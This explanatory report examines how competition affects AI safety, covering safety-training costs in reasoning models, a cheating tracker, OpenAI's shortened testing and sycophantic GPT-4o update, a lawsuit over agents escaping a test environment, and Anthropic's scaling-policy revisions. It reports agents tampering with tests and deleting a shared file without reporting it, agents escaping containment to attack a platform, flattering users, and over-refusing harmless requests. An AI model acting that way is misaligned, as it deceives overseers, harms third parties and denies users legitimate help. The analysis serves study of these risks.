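A subsidy for one firm has less predictable effects. When θ isn't too low, a small subsidy can reduce safety. A large enough one makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. The government would in effect be choosing a monopolist. The result also requires that the firm loses something in a disaster, and its loss might be small if most of the harm fell on other people.

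Jensen and colleagues define a safety-conscious firm as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. Subsidising such a firm usually improves safety if the firm is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only slightly more so. When safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises, subsidising the more productive firm is often better than helping the others catch up, because firms with similar capabilities have more reason to cut corners.

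Applying these rules requires some idea of θ, which probably differs between products. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it could be low or even negative for driverless cars, since people are unlikely to buy one that isn't safe. But a maker that lets an existing car drive itself on city streets as well as motorways gets more performance from the same technology, and must do more to keep the car equally safe. The model also includes computing power as the only input and doesn't allow firms to enter or leave the market, though a large subsidy would probably cause some to do so.

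### What safety training took from reasoning models

These models assume that making a system safer reduces its performance. Researchers can measure this loss for one kind of safeguard, safety training, by testing the same AI system before and after the training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained three open reasoning models, all built from the same base model, to refuse harmful requests, and compared the results of training each on two sets of 1,000 examples. They made the first set, DirectRefusal, by pairing each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The second set came from an existing dataset, SafeChain, and contains much longer reasoning.

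The researchers measured reasoning with two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions that were not in the models' training data and counting the harmful answers. The table gives the results for their main model, s1.1-32B.

| Stage | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
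| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After safety training with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training made the model more capable and much more likely to give harmful answers. DirectRefusal then removed almost all the harmful answers, but it reduced the model's reasoning ability by more than the earlier training had added. The model's score on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, fell from 40% to 13%. SafeChain lowered scores by about 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. SafeChain's developers had reported that training on it could improve reasoning on some tasks, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three tests.

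The researchers tested the other two models' reasoning only on GPQA, where each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points with SafeChain, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model can therefore lose performance without becoming safer, so a given loss of performance does not bring a fixed gain in safety.

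The training took very little computing power. Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and SafeChain took about fifteen. Almost all the drawbacks were in how the models behaved afterwards.

The safety score counts harmful answers, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score of zero. Huang and colleagues treat as harmful a question asking for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word", which many people would be happy for a model to answer. A low score may therefore partly reflect excessive caution, a further loss of performance that the reasoning tests don't measure.

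### How far better training reduces the loss

SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that this was why training on them did so little damage to DeepSeek's reasoning. People or other AI models usually write the examples for safety training, so the wording differs from what the model being trained would produce. Learning to imitate that wording may disturb abilities unrelated to safety. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy based on this idea.

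Xie and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the examples in its own words before training it on them. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the task, they used the original. They compared this method with ordinary training on three sets of safety examples, using a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% across four reasoning tests and gave safe responses 38.3% of the time across three safety tests.

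| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting removed about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning but lowered safety by 3 points. With STAR-1, it removed only a fifth, although ordinary training on STAR-1 had reduced reasoning much less to begin with. Across the experiments, models lost more reasoning ability the further training moved them from their original way of writing. Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise many such requests and needed little training to refuse them.

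The models' measured safety depended on the test. The R1-ACT models averaged 98.4% on the three safety tests but gave harmful answers to 40% of the questions in a fourth, which Huang and colleagues had used. Rewriting the examples did not change the 40% figure.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report almost no loss of reasoning ability on average. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens those that score well. A separate AI model scores answers to harmful requests on whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are consistent and free of harmful content, and whether a refusal offers useful advice. The training also includes mathematics, coding and general questions to maintain the model's other skills.

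At each step, the training works out one adjustment that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If they conflict, it corrects the safety adjustment to

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) × g_r

where g_s · g_r is negative when the adjustments pull against each other. Suppose reasoning improves towards the east, and the safety adjustment is 3 steps north and 1 step west. The correction removes the westward step and leaves the 3 steps north. This protects reasoning exactly only when the steps are very small, so Sun and colleagues can prove a limit on the total loss but can't guarantee that there will be none.

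For a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), average safety rose from 44% to 93%, while the average on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. This second average rose slightly for a smaller and a larger model. Some losses don't show in the averages. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two coding tests.

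Correcting the conflicting adjustments explains only part of this success. Without that correction, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on a mathematics test instead of 93.1%. Older methods also reduced performance less here than in the other experiments. STAR-1 lowered the model's performance by about 4 points, compared with 17 in the work of Xie and colleagues, who used a different model and different tests. The performance loss therefore depends on the model and the tests as well as the training method.

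Safety training also had a drawback that reasoning tests don't measure. The 7-billion-parameter model with these scores refused about 48% of harmless requests that were worded to resemble harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. When Sun and colleagues added such requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22%, and average safety on two of the tests fell from 99% to 96%. Ordinary users rarely send requests like these, so refusals would increase less in everyday use, but a nurse asking about fatal doses of a drug might notice the change.

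The method is also far more elaborate than ten minutes of training on refusals. To apply it to a 671-billion-parameter model, the researchers used 1,024 chips and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score the answers. A company using this method would keep more of its model's ability but need more computing power and engineers' time for safety.

These experiments show that the large losses come from particular training methods. If safety always required a fixed loss of reasoning, the same model trained on the same 1,000 examples would not lose 39 points in one version and 9 in another. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal left the model well short of the frontier, so its loss is weak evidence of how much performance a developer must give up for safety. No method here avoided every trade-off, though. The three papers also used openly available models and simplified training, so their figures don't show what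 a leading company gives up for safety.

### Cheating rates across companies

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, contains evidence that more capable commercial models are not always less safe. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models, and each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

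*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable public models, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, a model asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

Cheating rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, according to Faisal, and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small gaps between models mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

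Cheating is an unusual safety problem because it also makes the product perform worse. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program doesn't want it to tamper with the tests instead. This gives companies a commercial reason to reduce cheating, which they lack for harms their customers never notice.

The ranking also depends on the hazard being tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it will read, such as a web page. A company's rank on one test is therefore weak evidence of its overall safety.

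Comparing different companies' models can't isolate how much capability is lost to safety, because the companies also differ in their data, computing power, staff and training methods. Suppose one company can build a model that scores 90 on a capability test and cheats in 10% of runs, or one that scores 85 and cheats in 1%. A weaker company can choose between a score of 70 with 50% cheating and 68 with 20%. Whatever each chooses, the first company's model is more capable and cheats less. An outsider who saw only the released models might conclude that safety doesn't reduce capability, although each company must give up some capability to reduce cheating.

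Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 come from the same company, but a new version usually brings many changes besides safety training, so safety training may not explain the whole gap between them. The tracker also doesn't record how much capability, money or time either company gave up to get its result. A low rate might also come from training on similar tests, which could reduce cheating on those tests more than in real work. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

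Giving every model the same tests does make their results easier to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, found that developers and researchers measure safety with different attacks, numbers of attempts and ways of judging answers. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety separately instead of combining them into one score. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although Faisal points out that it also sells private ones to AI developers.

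Other measurements of cheating come with similar warnings. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to find cheating in its cybersecurity tests and treats the results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its figures reflect what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model.

Safety also depends on how much harm cheating does, which a cheating rate doesn't measure. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A weaker agent with the same tendency to cheat might not have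 been able to escape. A company that halves its model's cheating rate and then gives the model access to more important systems could therefore leave the public no safer, which would be another case of risk compensation.

A developer could directly measure how much safety work reduces a model's performance by training several copies of the model with different amounts of safety work and giving them all the same tests of capability, harmful behaviour and unnecessary refusal. Huang, Xie, Sun and their colleagues did much of this with open models. Only the company that owns a leading commercial model could run the full comparison on it, and outsiders would depend on that company to publish the results.

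## OpenAI's shortened safety tests and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, people involved in testing OpenAI's models told a newspaper that they no longer had enough time to test them before release, and blamed competition. Two weeks later, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. The company explained how its checks had missed the problem but did not mention competition.

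### Days instead of months

The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said that the staff and groups who assess OpenAI's models had recently had only days for the work, with fewer resources than before. The eight are unnamed, so readers can't judge how much each of them could see.

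One current tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher speaking under his own name, pointed out that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do, and added that "they're all in a rush".

GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, while testers had days for the reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. These periods are hard to compare because the six months may cover everything OpenAI did between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, while a few days may be the time one group had with one version of o3. Testers in 2025 could also reuse tests that earlier testers had to invent.

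OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can help find failures that a computer can recognise, but only if someone has specified what to look for. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, testers who hold 500 conversations a day would take 20 days on average to encounter it, while an automated system that holds 50,000 a day would encounter it about five times a day.

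Efficiency is a less convincing answer to the complaint about tests for misuse. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. These checks involve fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialised data, to find out how dangerous a skilled user could make it. The work requires custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, mentions a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o but none for newer models.

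This complaint is the best supported because anyone can check it against OpenAI's own document. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires such fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents its methods openly. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish how dangerous a fine-tuned version of a newer model would have been.

A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development. Later training can change how a model behaves, so a checkpoint may pass a test that the released model would fail. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, it added that outside assessors of o3 had received final release candidates as well as early checkpoints. If so, the value of their tests depends on how long they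 had with the final candidates.

More recent critics have asked for earlier testing. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argued that tests of the final version come too late to prevent accidents during development. The final version would still need its own tests, because only those cover what the public will use.

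The Financial Times report is good evidence that some testers had much less time than before and thought it was too little. It can't show how much OpenAI's total testing fell, or whether o3 was less safe as a result. The evidence about motive is less direct. Sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, but a tester who wasn't present when managers set the release date may only be inferring why they chose it.

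### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's next controversy involved an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could be a risk to mental health.

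OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens high-scoring answers. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

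Changes that are harmless on their own can do this together. In an invented example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each shift 20% of the weight to user approval, the honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but training rewards flattery when both are combined. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it said each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself.

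### Why users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

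None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The only warning came from expert testers, staff who talk with each new model to see how it behaves. Some said the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their impressions but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

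The favourable A/B result showed that users liked the model, but it was weak evidence that they had good reason to, because training and testing relied on the same kind of approval. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether it wins them by being useful or by flattering people.

Suppose that 10% of updates are seriously sycophantic, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the others. If testers feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it is seriously sycophantic rises from 10% to 25%. If users like sycophantic updates as often as other updates, a good A/B test result leaves that chance at 25%, no matter how many users take part. If they like 90% of sycophantic updates and only 60% of the others, a good result raises the chance to 33%, so under these assumptions the user approval that reassured OpenAI could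 have been a reason for more concern.

A vague warning is also harder to act on than a failed test, because a company can agree in advance what test score should stop a release. When a tester says a model feels wrong, managers must judge whether the problem is serious enough to justify a delay, which has obvious drawbacks. Before deciding whether to release the update, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what bothered them and built a test from those examples.

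### Competition or poor measurement?

Some facts are consistent with competitive pressure. AI companies compete for users, so user approval and usage are kinds of performance that help them compete. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it chose to release this one without resolving its testers' doubts. In the same month, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

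Other facts suggest an ordinary error. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, which would be unusual for a response to a rival's launch. Its standard checks gave favourable results, and it withdrew the update within days. A company with no rivals could have made the same mistake if it wanted people to enjoy its product and measured enjoyment by their ratings.

More testing time would have helped only if testers had looked for sycophancy. Competition might have affected safety earlier, when OpenAI decided how many people should turn research on emotional reliance into a test for new models. Such a staffing decision can reduce safety months before anyone sets a release date, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it. OpenAI didn't explain in its account why the test was missing, and a company describing its own mistake has little reason to admit that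 it rushed.

Judging by the published facts, poor measurement is enough to explain the failure. Competition may have made OpenAI less willing to wait, but the evidence for that is circumstantial, and the Financial Times sources described tests of other models.

The episode is also mixed evidence for the argument that customers make companies careful. Users' quick ratings encouraged the flattery, but their later feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem. Users could help correct the flattery because they noticed it, and a subtler form would have been harder for them to correct.

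### What companies study and publish

One company's mistake can't show whether AI companies in general neglect such problems. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what companies publish for wider evidence. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 are on safety and reliability.

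The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help identify papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and behavioural risks. The search terms for behavioural risks included "sycophancy" and "addictive". They divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

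Companies produced the equivalent of 1,527 papers, and 67 of them (4%) matched at least one of these areas. Only six matched the behavioural terms, and Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on people forming relationships with AI. OpenAI had to confront problems close to these a month after the study period ended.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just those on safety. By the same method of dividing credit, about 16% of company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. The companies' safety research concentrated on testing and aligning models before release.

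Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its product may invite lawsuits or lose customers. But the figure for universities, which have no chatbots to sell, was only 6%. The researchers suggest that the gap also exists because many people in the field concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves, and because academics can't easily get data on how people use commercial products. The comparison with universities therefore can't isolate the effect of competition.

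Keyword searches are also imprecise. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so the 4% includes work that has little to do with preventing harm. The search could miss relevant papers that use different words, such as one on emotional reliance.

Even a complete count of papers would be an imperfect measure of safety effort. A team that spends a year improving a filter may publish nothing, and a paper counts in full even if it has little effect on any product. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, which describe companies' safety tests of new models. They also cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons, in which case its paper count could fall even if its safety work did not. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance illustrates the opposite problem, since a company can study a risk and still release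 a model without testing for it.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would consider blocking a release over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was a matter of judgement. Under that rule, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the April update, but managers must still be willing to apply the rule when a release is due.

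OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes a broader programme in which independent groups examined GPT-5, released in August 2025, for risks including deception and cyberattacks. These tests didn't prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's internal experimental models. The next month, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

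In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. In this case, competition may have encouraged safety. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, though his pledge also followed public alarm about the attack.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations and their tasks.

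| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |

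These assessors can see much more than outsiders could in April 2025. Apollo is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and may publicly describe the limits on its work. Transluce's staff can read models' unedited reasoning and will review internal tests of the kind that missed GPT-4o's flattery. Transluce accepts no payment for the six-week pilot and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

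OpenAI still keeps considerable control. It decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and it can ask for confidential information to stay out of the public report. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This matters in races where firms build a lead in private, because rivals and the public wouldn't see those results.

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees could be especially valuable, since the warning in April 2025 came from employees' impressions, not a test. OpenAI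 answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law. The unfair competition claim concerns conduct towards the public and consumers, not a race between AI companies. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its claims "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes them to be true but has yet to prove them.

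California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and removed safeguards that its public models have. Removing safeguards can be reasonable in testing, because testers need to know what a model could do if it didn't refuse, but the environment must then be secure enough to contain it. The state says OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

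The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If every lab does have the problem, the cause could equally be shared competitive pressure or that nobody yet knows how to control such agents reliably.

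Even a victory for California might not settle whether competition was to blame. A company can put growth ahead of safety because it fears its rivals or because it wants more revenue, and a court could find OpenAI's conduct unlawful without deciding which motive applied. The evidence from the case could be more informative than the verdict. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If the court orders fuller disclosure, internal discussions of deadlines and rivals could provide the direct evidence of motive that is missing from both episodes of April 2025.

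## Safety promises under competition, from Anthropic's scaling policy to the 2026 slowdown

A company can promise in advance to put safety first, so that it is less likely to give in to competitive pressure later. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish such a promise as a detailed framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing a model if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, mainly because of what its rivals might do. Nine months later, it still chose to delay its next model.

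### A pause with an exception for rivals

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined.

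Anthropic called its scaling policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the exception to this commitment widened. The policy's 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if any other developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to act in that case.

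The broader exception covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. It also required Anthropic to judge how capable a rival's unreleased models were and how well the rival protected them, though companies keep most of this information private. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to resolve such doubts in its own favour.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
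|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic implies it will pause | Anthropic implies it will pause | Anthropic no longer implies a pause |
| How rivals affect safeguards | Anthropic may loosen them in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower them if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic adds some stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

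The change in the bottom row matters even though every version takes account of rivals. Suppose two firms start with strong safeguards, and each promises to keep them unless the other's are weaker. If both keep that promise, their safeguards stay strong. But if they start with weak safeguards, and each promises to strengthen them only once the other does, neither ever has to strengthen its own.

Even if both firms start with the higher level of safeguards, a single mistake can lead them to lower it. If each year there is a 10% chance that either firm wrongly concludes the other has cut its safeguards and lowers its own in response, the chance that both are still at the higher level after five years is 59% (0.9^5).

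### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 of its scaling policy was that the danger depends on every leading developer. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons that have less to do with competition. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

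Some of the stronger safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation whose highest security standard for model weights, Security Level 5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this standard "currently not possible" and expects companies to need help from national security agencies to meet it. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by this stage, but federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

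Anthropic could have kept its original promise on paper by defining ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The old rules had also given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said this was becoming harder to rule out. If the model could, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its scaling policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that could double the pace of progress. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it didn't avoid the subject. But an outsider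 can't tell whether it removed the threshold because it was badly defined or because a model was about to reach it.

These statements are more direct evidence about competition than outsiders usually get, because a company is saying that its rivals' conduct changed its safety policy. But the company is explaining its own retreat, and blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a pause would have been expensive. The problems with testing would also have existed without competitors.

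### What the new policy kept and lost

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic itself will keep at least the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced in May 2025. RAND's Security Level 4, meant to stop state-level hackers from stealing model weights, is now only a recommendation for the industry.

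Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists safety goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company decided to proceed. They also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant extra risks.

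Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the changes. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, and no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company wouldn't honour.

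Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have meant publicly breaking a promise. A pause would also have been costly, and therefore a convincing sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publish a report that called the risk unacceptable and deploy the model anyway, and they doubted that this would provoke the same reaction. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the reports.

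The new system still relied heavily on self-reporting. Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, and it had to get independent review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund suggested easy commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

Later versions dealt with some of these complaints but did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.1, from April, states more clearly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in force since 26 May and the newest as of summer 2026, mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

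The original policy had some influence before Anthropic weakened it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. California, New York and the European Union then drew on the same ideas for their rules. Competition can therefore spread a safety practice, at least when companies can adopt it without giving up much.

### OpenAI's exception

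OpenAI included a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which sets out how it will manage severe risks from its models. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

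OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect. It applies after a rival has released a system, which outsiders can observe. Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival was about to build. The public announcement also makes it harder to lower standards quietly.

The condition about overall risk protects less than it appears to. Suppose a rival's release creates a 10% risk of a disaster, and each further company that relaxes its safeguards adds 1 percentage point. Each can truthfully say that it adds little risk, but if five companies relax their safeguards, the total rises to 15%. The promise to remain more protective than the rival sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on how careful the least careful company is.

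### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement on slowing AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the speed-up he expected to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

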